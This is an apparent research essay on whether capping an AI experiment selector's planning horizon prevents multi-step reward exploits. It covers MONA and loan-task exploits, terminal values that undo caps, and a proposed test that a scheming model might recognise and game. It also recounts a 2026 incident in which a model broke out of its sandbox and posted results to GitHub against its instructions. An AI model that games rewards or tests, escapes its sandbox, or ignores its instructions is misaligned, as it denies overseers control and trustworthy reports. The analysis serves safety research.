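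### When approval depends on the outcome

Approval protects against multi-step exploits only if it doesn't depend on what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan task, in which a model summarises an application and then makes a decision from the summary. They gave the summary to a frozen model, one that training no longer changes, and had it make the decision. They then used the reward for that decision, instead of an overseer's opinion, as approval for the summary.

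The exploit returned, even though training still optimised a single step. The model learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to take nationality into account. Freezing the second model prevents the two steps from adapting to each other, but it leaves a path from the summary to the score:

> summary → frozen model's decision → reward → approval

Training strengthens whatever moves the frozen model's decision in the profitable direction, even if no one understands why it works. An overseer who only reads the summary and judges whether it looks useful does not reward it for its effect on that decision. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a model under ordinary training first learned a form of the exploit that needed little coordination between the two steps, and only later a better form that needed more. This helps explain why a frozen partner was enough.

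They rank six ways of producing approval by how safe they expect them to be. In the safest, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves after the action. This is also the most restrictive, because it gives no credit for plans the overseers could not carry out. In the second, which the main experiments used, overseers judge how useful the action looks if the AI system carries on with the task. Delegating the forecast to a research team or a prediction market comes third. The fourth and fifth methods simulate the rest of the task, with the overseer completing it in the fourth and the AI system in the fifth. Waiting for the real outcome comes last because it recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

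Filan suggested that the danger arises when a forecaster foresees that an action will lead to a high reward but misses the disreputable route to it. A forecaster who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the action because of it, and one who foresees both the reward and the route can object. Lindner thought the dangerous case unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, but he agreed that a prediction market could fit the description, since some traders might spot the exploit and bet on the high reward.

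Rollout, the simulation method used in Bayesian optimisation, resembles outcome-based approval. If it simulates the rest of the campaign, the selector gains from any early experiment that sets up a later exploit, provided that the simulated rule would complete the exploit. One advantage of simulation over real outcomes is that the system gains nothing from exploiting real-world features that the simulator leaves out.

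### An overseer learned from data

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task correctly, which no real overseer would have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, tried to replace that policy with a learned overseer. He trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves, one to predict the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of the exploit. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The second classifier needs examples labelled as exploits, so somebody must already have recognised the exploit, and MONA was meant to make that unnecessary.

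Heath compared the best learned overseer with the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released from their neural-network experiments.

| | Ordinary training | MONA with ideal approval | MONA with the best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits the reward | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shows the intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Fails the task | 0.7% | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

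The percentages are rates of each behaviour at the end of training. Heath calculated the first two columns from the released files without repeating that training, so they confirm the original result but do not independently reproduce it.

The last column provides little evidence about safety, because an agent that usually fails to push even one box into the hole has hardly any opportunity to push in two. If the training steps are moves in the grid, as the software normally counts them, 1,536 steps amount to about 30 full-length episodes. The agent's average score under the corrected reward was −0.36, compared with −0.50 for an agent that achieves nothing in 50 moves.

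Heath acknowledges that the learned approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. Longer training might produce the intended behaviour, or it might bring the exploit back. His other learned-approval runs, which used at most 3,072 steps and horizons of one or four moves, did not return to heavy exploitation either. But four moves are probably too few to complete the exploit from many positions. Most of the results come from a single run of each configuration. Heath's paper has not been peer reviewed, whereas Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA at a major machine-learning conference in 2025.

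### Limits in training and limits at the moment of choice

The language-model and neural-network experiments restrict which actions training reinforces, but not the calculations the finished model makes when it acts. A horizon cap restricts those calculations but not the training, so a laboratory could have either safeguard without the other. For example, it might put a model trained with MONA inside a program that searches ten experiments ahead, or use a planner capped at three steps to choose among proposals from a model trained on whole campaigns.

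The main Camera Dropbox experiment is closer to a cap than this contrast suggests, because it trains no neural network. For each position, the program uses the known effects of every move to work backwards and find the next k moves with the best total score. The agent takes the first of these moves, then does the same at the next position. This is essentially receding-horizon selection, so the results are fairly direct evidence about a limit at the moment of choice. However, the agent with approval has help that a strict cap would exclude.

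The task still differs from choosing experiments in two important ways. The agent sees the whole grid, so it has no belief state to update. One move also does much less than one experiment. Suppose a selector can adjust a sensor so that its readings agree more closely without becoming more accurate, and the selector's statistical model treats this agreement as real precision. The adjustment itself yields no information, but it makes the next two measurements appear very informative. This scheme resembles blocking the camera, and its three steps fit within k = 3.

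Heath suggests automated experimental design as an area for future work on MONA, but reports no experiments on it. He worries about a multi-step version of p-hacking, in which a system collects data selectively, stops when the results look good and then rewrites the hypothesis to match. Each decision may look defensible. An overseer who rewards statistical significance would encourage this, while one who only checks that the system followed a preregistered plan might prevent discoveries.

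Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to demonstrate MONA in much more realistic settings but at the time found it hard to train language models over many steps. He does not think anyone would build a practical coding system like the one in the first task, and he regards the tasks as simplified models of particular failures.

A brief search found no 2026 experiments that limit a planner's horizon at the moment of choice and measure whether it behaves more safely. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists receding-horizon replanning among the methods for safer planning, along with checks on intermediate goals and explicit limits on tool use and cost. It notes that such methods usually trade some autonomy and performance for predictability. However, a system that replans after every step can still have a very long horizon.

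*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) does analyse a limit at the moment of choice, but in terms of lost reward. In its example, a planner repeatedly chooses between two paths. Neither gives any reward for k steps, then one gives a reward on step k + 1. A k-step planner rates the paths equally and, if it always breaks the tie the wrong way, gets no reward. In an episode of length H, the best policy collects the reward ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ times, which is 12 times for H = 50 and k = 3.

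The same construction works if the prize is the payoff from an exploit. A planner with k = 3 neither prefers nor avoids the path to an exploit that pays off on the fourth step. If it breaks ties at random, it will take the harmful path about half the time.

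## Whether the cap holds when the model improves

A laboratory that caps its selector at three experiments will eventually replace the model that predicts the results. A better model can undermine the cap in two ways. People may find that the selector now does better with a longer horizon and raise the cap, k. Or the selector may begin to take distant consequences into account while k stays at three. Only the first change is visible in the settings.

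### Why the best horizon lengthens

Short plans work better when the model is inaccurate, as in the simulated campaigns, because errors build up from step to step. In 2015, Nan Jiang and colleagues (a different Jiang from the one behind BINOCULARS) proved a bound on how much a planner loses because of these errors, and later papers restate it. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem as overfitting, in which the planner chooses a plan that looks good only because of mistakes in the model.

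The theorem concerns a planner that sees the state of its world, knows the rewards, and has estimated from data how actions change the state. Let γ be the discount rate by which people judge the results, and let β be a rate no higher than γ that the planner uses instead. With high probability,

> loss ≤ (γ − β) / ((1 − γ)(1 − β)) × R + 2R / (1 − β)² × √( ln(2SAP / δ) / 2m )

R is the largest reward, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and m the number of times the planner has sampled each action in each state. P is the number of policies that could be optimal at rate β under some model, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

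The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it falls to zero when β equals γ. The second is the loss from relying on an imperfect model. It grows with β, because longer plans accumulate more error and because P also grows. More data reduces only the second term, so the β that minimises the total increases. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) gives a version with an extra factor of β in the second term.

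The table gives an example of how far the cap can move, using γ = 0.9, R = 1, δ = 0.05, ten states and two actions. P is calculated with the formula 11e^β − 10, which Arumugam and colleagues fitted to random problems of this size. A discount rate of β corresponds to a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − β) steps. No planner can lose more than 10, so any larger figure is uninformative.

| Samples of each action in each state | 1 step (β = 0) | 2 steps (β = 0.5) | 3.3 steps (β = 0.7) | 5 steps (β = 0.8) | 10 steps (β = 0.9) |
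|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 11.4 | 15.8 | 43.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 4.4 |

With 1,000 samples, a horizon of about three steps has the lowest bound in the row, so limiting the horizon to that length loses nothing by this measure. With 10,000 samples, the same limit leaves the bound at 7.1, while the full horizon would lower it to 4.4.

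These are worst-case figures, and real planners do much better. Arumugam and colleagues repeated an experiment on random ten-state problems from the 2015 paper. They used 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short recordings of random behaviour. Intermediate discount rates performed best even with so little data, and the best rate rose with more recordings.

Khetarpal and colleagues extend the result to a planner that meets a series of related tasks. The best horizon lengthens as the planner completes more tasks, gathers more data on the present one, or gives more weight to correct prior knowledge. This is the closest case to a model upgrade, since a new general-purpose model starts a campaign with knowledge of many past experiments. Khetarpal and colleagues propose rules that slowly raise the planning discount rate as knowledge accumulates. A selector with such a rule would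 eventually reach any fixed cap.

Like the theorems on power-seeking, this one does not strictly cover a horizon cap or a selector that works from a belief state. The two opposing effects should still occur, and their importance depends on how much longer plans can improve results. Where returns diminish, greedy selection keeps its 63% guarantee even with a perfect model. But the simulated campaigns in which a fourth step added almost nothing used models that were often wrong, so that result may not hold with a better model.

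The pressure on the cap will also vary between experiments. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the planning horizon vary from state to state according to a learned estimate of the model's error. In one test, a maze of four rooms, the model is exact in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. Their method plans far ahead in the first three and hardly at all in the fourth, and it does better than a fixed horizon. In a laboratory, an upgrade could make the model much more accurate for a familiar assay than for a new one, so that a cap of three steps would seriously limit planning for the familiar assay but do no harm for the new one.

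### Measurements in learned world models

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a situation changes after each action, usually using a compressed internal description of it. *HaM-World* (2026) directly measures how performance varies with planning horizon in such a model. Its planner controls simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole or a running "cheetah". The researchers trained the model with a horizon of six steps, then changed only the horizon, not the network's weights.

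| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best return (and its horizon) | Return at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 |
| Reaching a target | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task, and at 20 steps returns on three of the four tasks were below their starting level. The two tasks that gained from longer plans had the smallest prediction errors at 20 steps. That fits the theory, although four tasks are too few to establish it and errors on different tasks may not be comparable.

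The horizons in the table do not translate into numbers of experiments, because each step is a brief movement of a joint. The planner also tried the same number of action sequences at every horizon, so it searched less thoroughly as the horizon grew, which may explain part of the decline. It added a learned terminal value to every plan, so even its six-step plans took later rewards into account. A strict cap would therefore probably have done worse at short horizons than the table suggests.

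*HaM-World* does not vary the accuracy of the model. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, by the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh (2026), compares three trained versions of one world model whose single-step prediction errors differ by a factor of seven, and its results complicate the theory. Each version plans a route for a point moving between two rooms. On goals 25 video frames away, the more accurate versions did better. On goals 100 frames away, the least accurate version succeeded in 80% of attempts and the other two in 26% and 14%. So a more accurate model can be worse at longer plans, and a laboratory cannot tell from prediction accuracy alone how much an upgrade will increase the pressure to raise the cap.

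### One step of search and a whole campaign of foresight

Singh later traced the puzzle to how the planner scored the states in which its short plans ended. A terminal value provides that score, and it is also the simplest way for the effective horizon to grow while k stays fixed.

Take a selector that searches one experiment ahead and then adds a terminal value T, which may depend on the number of experiments left. Its best score in belief state b, with n experiments left, is

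> W(b, n) = max over e of { g(b, e) + E[ T(b′, n − 1) ] }

Suppose T is exact, so that T(b′, n − 1) = V(b′, n − 1) for every belief state. Substituting V for T turns the right-hand side into the Bellman equation for the whole campaign. W(b, n) therefore equals V(b, n), and the highest-scoring experiment is the one a full-campaign planner would choose. The same substitution works for any number of search steps k, so k does not affect the choice when T is exact.

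An approximate terminal value T can be enough to undo the cap. If T is never wrong by more than η, each candidate's score is wrong by at most η, and the chosen experiment falls short of the best one by at most 2η. In the toy case with the two-round instrument, a half-built instrument with two rounds left is worth 1 bit. The alternative is a weak probe now, worth 0.1 bit, followed by two more worth 0.16 bit together, for a total of 0.26 bit. The selector therefore starts to build as long as its estimates are wrong by less than 0.37 bit, which is half the difference. Since there is 1 bit to learn in total, a terminal value that is wrong by a third of that would still undo a cap of one.

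Designers have good reasons to add such an estimate, and some do so in safety research. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a "shield" that checks whether an agent's next action would leave it able to reach a safe stop. If it would not, a planner searches n steps ahead for a safe alternative with the highest

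> Σ γ^i R(s_i, a_i) + γ^n Q(s_n, a_n), with i running from 0 to n − 1

Q is the agent's learned estimate of total future reward. In one illustration, two paths around an obstacle look equally good within the planner's horizon. The planner avoids the path that leads towards a puddle beyond the horizon, because Q is lower in that direction. Across 13 benchmarks, the method earned 29% more reward after training than an earlier shield that fell back on a fixed manoeuvre such as stopping.

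This system's safety comes from a strict check on every state in the plan, so planning further ahead does not reduce it. A horizon cap has no such check, so engineers who added a terminal value to recover lost performance would remove the cap's protection, even if they left k unchanged.

### A distance learned from recordings

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, August 2026) showed how much a terminal value can affect planning at a fixed search depth. The planner in the two-room world imagines five steps, covering 25 frames, and compares the imagined end of each plan with the goal. The original comparison measures how different the two are in the network's internal representation. This difference is a kind of terminal value, but a poor one. It hardly changes once the goal is more than 80 units away, and beyond about 120 units it starts to fall, so moving away from the goal can look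 like progress. Of the 37 failures on distant goals, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began.

Singh replaced the comparison with a small network that estimates how many frames lie between two situations. The network learned from pairs of frames from the same recording, labelled with the number of frames between them. A simpler replacement read each situation's position from the internal description and measured the straight-line distance between the two. The table gives the share of goals reached in 50 attempts.

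| World model | Distance to goal | Original comparison | Straight-line distance | Learned number of frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's version | 25 frames | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Singh's version | 100 frames | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| Original developers' version | 100 frames | 14% | 70% | 34% |

With Singh's version of the world model, the learned estimate removed the drop in success on distant goals. Singh kept the search depth at five steps, tried the same number of plans, and did not retrain the world model. A limit on search depth would therefore have applied equally to a system that reached a quarter of the distant goals and one that reached nearly all of them.

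The learned estimate also reflected an obstacle beyond the reach of the search. A wall with one door divides the two rooms. For pairs of points the same distance apart, the estimate was 24% higher when the wall lay between them. An estimate trained on records of finished laboratory campaigns could similarly rate a belief state as far from an answer because an instrument was missing. The recordings in Singh's study ran to about 100 frames, four times the planner's horizon, so the information about what lay beyond that horizon came from the data.

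The third row of the table is relevant to model upgrades. The original developers' world model makes larger errors, so the situations it predicts look less like real frames, and the learned estimate is inaccurate on them. Even after Singh retrained the estimate on predicted situations as well, the system reached only 34% of distant goals, compared with 98% with the more accurate model. If that pattern is general, improving the world model lengthens the effective horizon of a system that already has a terminal value, even if nobody changes k or the estimate. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one tiny world and one training run of each version, and the versions differ in several other ways.

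### What a language model finds promising

A selector may have a terminal value that nobody has labelled as one. Suppose a laboratory ranks experiments by expected information gain and adds a bonus when a language model rates an experiment as promising. The model learned what counts as promising from accounts of research, which include how projects turned out, so its rating can include an estimate of the experiment's value to the rest of the campaign. In the toy case, a bonus of slightly more than 0.1 bit is enough to make a greedy selector build the instrument, even if it takes longer to finish than the cap allows. A better language model would make these ratings more farsighted without any visible change to the program around it.

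Whether this breaks the cap depends on what the language model does in the system. Hassoon and Dredze's *Capability-Gated Planning* defines its class of short-sighted selectors by the scoring rule alone. A selector that maximises information gain over predicted results stays in the class however it gets its candidates, so a language model can propose experiments without extending the horizon of the score. The model can still steer the campaign through the candidates it lists, either by combining several stages into one experiment or by listing only things to build.

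A language model might also supply the predicted results used to calculate the score. The score is then still formally within the cap, but it is only as reliable as the predictions. A model that wrongly predicts an informative result from building an instrument gives building a high score at k = 1. People can find such errors fairly quickly, because every prediction in a three-step score concerns one of the next three experiments, but they may not learn until the end of the campaign whether a terminal value was right.

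Hassoon and Dredze suggest two next steps for their planner. They would train its terminal value, an estimate of the remaining cost, on completed searches labelled in hindsight, and they would use a language model with fixed weights to propose experiments. They want to find instruments worth building, so greater foresight is the whole purpose of the design.

### Foresight inside a network

A network trained over whole campaigns, like Shen and Huan's, can have foresight even if the surrounding program does no search. In principle, it could have learned which experiments tend to lead to good results, or it could work through later moves internally. There is some evidence for the second possibility in chess. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of a strong chess program with its search switched off and found that it represents the best move two turns ahead and uses that information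 to choose its current move. Chess training rewards winning the whole game, so this does not show that a network trained on immediate information gain would develop the same ability.

A network can also acquire foresight through imitation. *HaM-World* trains a small network to copy the actions its planner chose, then uses the copy to suggest starting points for later searches. Banerjee and colleagues train their policy on the recovery plans their planner finds. Similarly, a laboratory that trained a "greedy" selector on the past choices of an uncapped planner, or of experienced scientists, could give the selector some of their foresight.

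### Training loops around the selector

A selector trained only on immediate reward may sit inside a larger process that rewards something else. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues, examines this problem. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data it will later receive. The system learns from its ordinary rewards in an inner loop, while an outer loop compares the results of several such systems and adjusts how they learn.

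One method of this kind, population-based training, runs many learners in parallel. After a fixed interval, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including their weights and training settings. Krueger and colleagues single it out because it gives the outer loop more control than most similar methods.

The toy case shows how such a loop could favour foresight. Suppose the instrument takes one round to build, each learner's inner loop rewards only immediate information, and the outer loop compares totals after three rounds. Most learners probe three times and gain about 0.26 bit. A few build first, perhaps by random variation, and gain the full bit. The outer loop copies these builders. The inner loop then discourages building, because building brings no reward in its own round, so the outcome depends on which loop has more influence. But the outer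 loop spans three rounds, and inspecting the learners' reward would not show this.

A laboratory may run an outer loop without thinking of it as training. If its engineers try two versions of a selector on full campaigns and keep the one that finds more, they select for whatever raised the total, including foresight beyond the cap. One such comparison probably has little effect, but an automated process that makes hundreds between updates could have a large one.

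### A test of the effective horizon

Because foresight can enter in so many ways, inspecting the program is not enough, and a laboratory would want to measure the selector's behaviour. The indistinguishability lemma suggests a test. A selector limited to d steps cannot prefer the first of d + 1 builds to a useless action of equal cost, so one that consistently does is planning more than d steps ahead. Hassoon and Dredze do not propose this test, which is an inference from the lemma.

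The menu offers two things to build, one of which is a distractor build from Hassoon and Dredze's result about random exploration. Both have the same price and prerequisites, but only the other build begins the chain that leads to a decisive reading; the distractor leads nowhere. The selector receives a full description of both chains, and neither first build provides any information about the question. This is a better comparison than one with doing nothing, which could mislead because some selectors favour new equipment for its own sake or break ties in favour of building.

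As in the toy case, a chain of d builds is enough to put the reading out of reach. The predictions for a selector with a cap of three are as follows.

| Builds needed before the reading | Selector limited to three steps | Selector that looks further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Prefers the useful build | Prefers the useful build |
| 3 | No preference | Prefers the useful build if it sees at least four steps ahead |
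| 4 | No preference | Prefers the useful build if it sees at least five steps ahead |

Testers use the short chains to check that the selector understands the menu. The selector's effective horizon is at least the length of the longest chain it reliably starts, plus one. If the testers shuffle the names and order of the two builds, a selector with no preference should pick the useful one about half the time. The chance that it would pick the useful one 15 or more times in 20 independent trials is about 2%.

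Repetition matters because scores are often estimates. In most of their runs, Hassoon and Dredze estimated information gain from 300 simulated results per candidate. The success of greedy selection was sensitive to sampling error near the point where direct probing became good enough. A selector that explores at random will also start the useful chain now and then, so one such choice is not conclusive.

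A failed test is good evidence that the score contains something beyond the permitted steps, once the testers have ruled out informative builds and leaks in the wording. A pass is much weaker evidence that the cap holds. A farsighted selector may decline the chain because the instrument takes too many resources to build, so the builds should need few resources and the reading should be decisive. Its foresight may also be limited to subjects it has learned about. A terminal value trained on ten years of protein assays could be useless in an invented puzzle about locked boxes but still let the selector plan far ahead in the next protein campaign. The test also measures foresight about information, and a selector might show no preference between two microscopes but favour an action that leads to wider computer access five rounds later. The test should therefore include some chains that end in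 permissions as well as chains that end in readings.

The most troublesome case is a model that recognises the test. A menu with a perfect instrument at the end of a neatly numbered chain does not look like ordinary laboratory work. A capable language model might infer that the testers want short-sighted choices and make them, for the same reason that Carlsmith expects a scheming system to behave well until deployment. The testers could make the test harder to spot by taking menus from real campaigns and changing only what one of the builds leads to. They could also search the records of ordinary campaigns for builds that produced a benefit more than k rounds after they began, though neither step would rule out the problem.

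### Keeping the score short-sighted

The best protection against a selector that games the test is a score that people can recalculate. Under a strict cap, an experiment's score depends only on its cost and the predicted results of the next k experiments. A separate program can calculate the information gain from those predictions and choose the experiment. If the language model only supplies the predictions, its opinion of an experiment cannot directly affect the score. An auditor can repeat the calculation and check that the selector's choice matches it. This would expose a hidden bonus even in a model that passes every behavioural test, but it would not expose dishonest predictions.

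The same design rules out a learned terminal value, even if it is called a measure of promise, an estimate of remaining cost or a "distance to the answer". It also rules out approval based on a frozen model's judgement, which brought the exploit back in the loan task. Training needs a matching limit. The laboratory can train the predictor on how accurately it forecasts results, and compare new versions of the selector by their forecasts or by what they gain within k rounds. Comparing them by the success of whole campaigns would create an outer loop.

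The system should then be tested again after every model update, because an update can change the predictions, the list of candidates and any ratings at once, while k stays the same. The menus and scoring should stay fixed between updates so that the results are comparable. In Singh's first study, changing only how the evaluation defined the goal cut one world model's success rate from 84% to 8%, with the same weights, planner and 50 starting points. A change of that size between two rounds of testing could easily be mistaken for a change in the selector's effective horizon.

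## Who would accept the cost

A horizon cap means missing some discoveries and running new tests after every model update to keep the cap in force. It is hard to judge whether anyone would accept this, because most of the evidence is what researchers have written about similar limits and what AI developers did in 2026. Neither the safety papers nor the developers' policies mention a laboratory that caps its selector's horizon, or a survey asking laboratories whether they would.

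### What safety researchers say about the price

Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, do not recommend it for today's systems. They reason that these systems can do only limited harm, while MONA may reduce performance. A system trained this way won't learn strategies that people can't follow, whether harmful or excellent. They illustrate how hard such strategies are to judge with a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought move 37 of the second game was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring moves for their long-run promise would probably have given it a low score.

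Go has an exact reward, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward may be wrong, a strange plan with a high score could be a discovery or an exploit, and people can't always tell which. Farquhar and colleagues want methods like MONA to be ready before AI systems become strongly superhuman, when exploits could do much more damage. A strict cap is harsher than MONA because it limits foresight without using approval to make up for it, so their reasoning counts even more against a general cap today. They acknowledge that a short-sighted system is sometimes good enough without approval, which may be true of laboratories whose experiments have diminishing returns.

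*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's research plans, raises a similar objection: a naive limit might produce systems that cannot plan for the long term and so are unsuitable for many of the uses people want. The paper suggests approval as a remedy. Its assessment is less favourable for methods that weaken a system's planning across the board, such as choosing at random among the best few per cent of actions, and it describes them as unlikely to be worth the lost performance. A short horizon at least leaves performance over short spans intact.

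The same paper recommends that developers measure what they lose by using a safer design, in conditions as close as possible to real use. MONA's language-model experiments had only two steps, so they give little idea of what developers would lose by limiting the planning horizon over a campaign of 200 experiments.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* predicts strong incentives to train AI systems on long-term goals, because people want things like the highest possible company profit over the next year. But it argues that short-horizon systems can do long-horizon work if people check each step. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year and has no idea how. An AI system proposes a plan, then a next step whenever circumstances change, and its only goal is a high rating from the person for the current proposal. If the person can recognise a good step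 without being able to think of it, the system's best way to earn that rating is to propose steps that lead to the billion. If the system can fool the person, the likely result is a plan that looks good but fails, which is less dangerous than a plan designed to give the system power.

A selector could work in the same way. It might propose building a detector that nobody had thought of, and scientists might see at once why it would help. Their ratings would bring long-range value back into the score, so the cap would not be strict, but the selector's foresight would be limited to what the scientists could follow.

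Carlsmith lists several reasons for doubt. Some long-term work may be too hard for people to check. Developers may not know how to build a system with only short-term goals, and someone could easily turn such a system into a dangerous long-term planner. Training a system directly on long-term goals might also work better, in which case developers who chose the safer arrangement would fall behind their competitors.

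Long-range training is also difficult, however. *Scheming AIs* points out that a developer can't train a system through many year-long attempts to raise a company's profit, because there isn't time. A laboratory whose experiments take months has the same problem. It couldn't train a selector on hundreds of real campaigns, so it would have to rely on simulations or expert judgement. The loss from a cap is the difference between the capped selector and the uncapped one the laboratory could actually build, which may be much less capable than an ideal full-campaign planner.

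Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, warns that safety strategies which limit what a system can do may become obsolete as developers scale up the most capable systems. Such a strategy can still be worthwhile if it helps people find another that scales better. Carlsmith also expects people to use a technology less when they can't make it safe, just as they wouldn't fly if planes crashed all the time. If that is right, a serious accident with a selector that plans far ahead could make laboratories much more willing to accept a cap.

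### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

OpenAI's July 2026 post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture in geometry, but during limited internal use it also took unauthorised actions. In one test, it was trying to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, and had been told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

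OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new evaluations based on the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until a user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access. The post doesn't mention shortening the model's planning horizon.

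In this episode, OpenAI accepted a pause, new tests and some unnecessary interruptions to make the model safer. The episode doesn't show that OpenAI considered a cap and rejected it, but OpenAI built this model to work for a long time and chose safeguards that preserved that ability. A developer in this position would probably find monitoring easier to accept than a limit on planning.

A cap also might not have prevented the GitHub incident. OpenAI blames the model's persistence, and a system that plans only three steps ahead can still make new attempts for an hour. Limiting the length of the session would have reduced the number of attempts more directly. A monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions can also detect gradual accumulation, which a cap permits. But a cap removes the reward for a distant payoff before the system acts, so a laboratory might have reason to use both a cap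 and a monitor.

At Anthropic, the argument was about competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy, recounts that Anthropic had earlier committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with narrower commitments:

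| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed the competitors' risk reduction, and delay until it can |
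| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's reason for easing its safety restrictions is that the total risk depends on all developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advanced. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

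A revision in April made clear that Anthropic may also pause in other situations. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, keeps that wording and adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic may therefore pause even when it is not ahead, but it no longer promises to pause whatever its competitors do.

The February change concerns catastrophic risks and doesn't cover planning horizons, so we can't infer from it whether Anthropic would accept a cap. But its reasoning applies to any safeguard that slows one developer while rivals remain unrestricted. A cap on one kind of research tool would require a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, and it might spread in the way the third row of the table describes. One developer would have to adopt it first and show that it greatly reduced risk for a sacrifice that others could also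 make.

In its policy, Anthropic now treats lists of required controls for future models as too rigid, and asks instead what argument a developer can make that its systems are safe. A cap would be one piece of evidence in that argument. The policy also requires Anthropic's public risk reports to cover any internal model that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A developer could use such a report to disclose the planning horizon of its research systems, although the policy does not call for this.

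### What a campaign would cost

A laboratory would face a more ordinary calculation than a company racing to build the most capable model. As an invented example, suppose a campaign has 200 experiments at $500 each, and a cap means the laboratory has to run 10% more to get the same result. The 20 extra experiments would add $10,000 to the original $100,000. Most of the simulated studies compared results after a fixed number of experiments, so we can't tell from them how many more experiments would make up the difference.

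The extra experiments also take time, and the cap may prevent the result altogether if it depends on an instrument that the selector won't start to build. A rough total is

> expected cost = x × N × c + t × D + p × V

Here x is the number of extra experiments as a share of N, the number planned, and c is the price of each experiment. The delay lasts t days and costs D a day. V is the value of the result, and p is the chance that the campaign misses that result because neither the selector nor anyone else builds the necessary instrument.

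If the result is worth $1 million, a 1% chance of missing it costs $10,000 on average, the same as the 20 extra experiments. If the result is worth $10 million, a 0.1% chance of missing it costs as much. A laboratory that budgeted only for the extra experiments could therefore overlook most of the cost.

Sometimes a capped system can reach the same answer by another route, and the cap then costs the laboratory extra money. In the earlier example with three builds and a probe that is right 51% of the time, at $500 a unit, the best policy would spend $5,000 and a selector with k = 2 would spend about $1.66 million. If the probe were right 60% of the time, the selector would spend about $16,500. Before accepting a cap, a laboratory would want to know how well its existing methods can answer the question without a new instrument.

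Delay can also cost far more than the experiments. The table shows the effect of running the 20 extra experiments one after another on equipment that works around the clock.

| Time for one experiment | Delay | Cost at $1,000 a day | Cost at $100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 20 hours | About $800 | About $83,000 |
| One day | 20 days | $20,000 | $2 million |
| 30 days | 600 days | $600,000 | $60 million |

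The longest times in the table are realistic in some fields. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, contrast mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in seconds, with the search for new materials, where a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and indicates only indirectly whether a material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and researchers still have to interpret the result. Running experiments in parallel would shorten the delay, but fewer experiments could then build on the results of earlier ones.

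### Which laboratories might pay

A cap has no effect when the selector would not have planned any further without it. This may be true in many academic laboratories, since greedy selection is already common. An academic group that did want longer plans would probably notice the cost of extra experiments first, because the money comes out of a fixed grant. A few weeks' delay might matter less, unless another group was about to publish.

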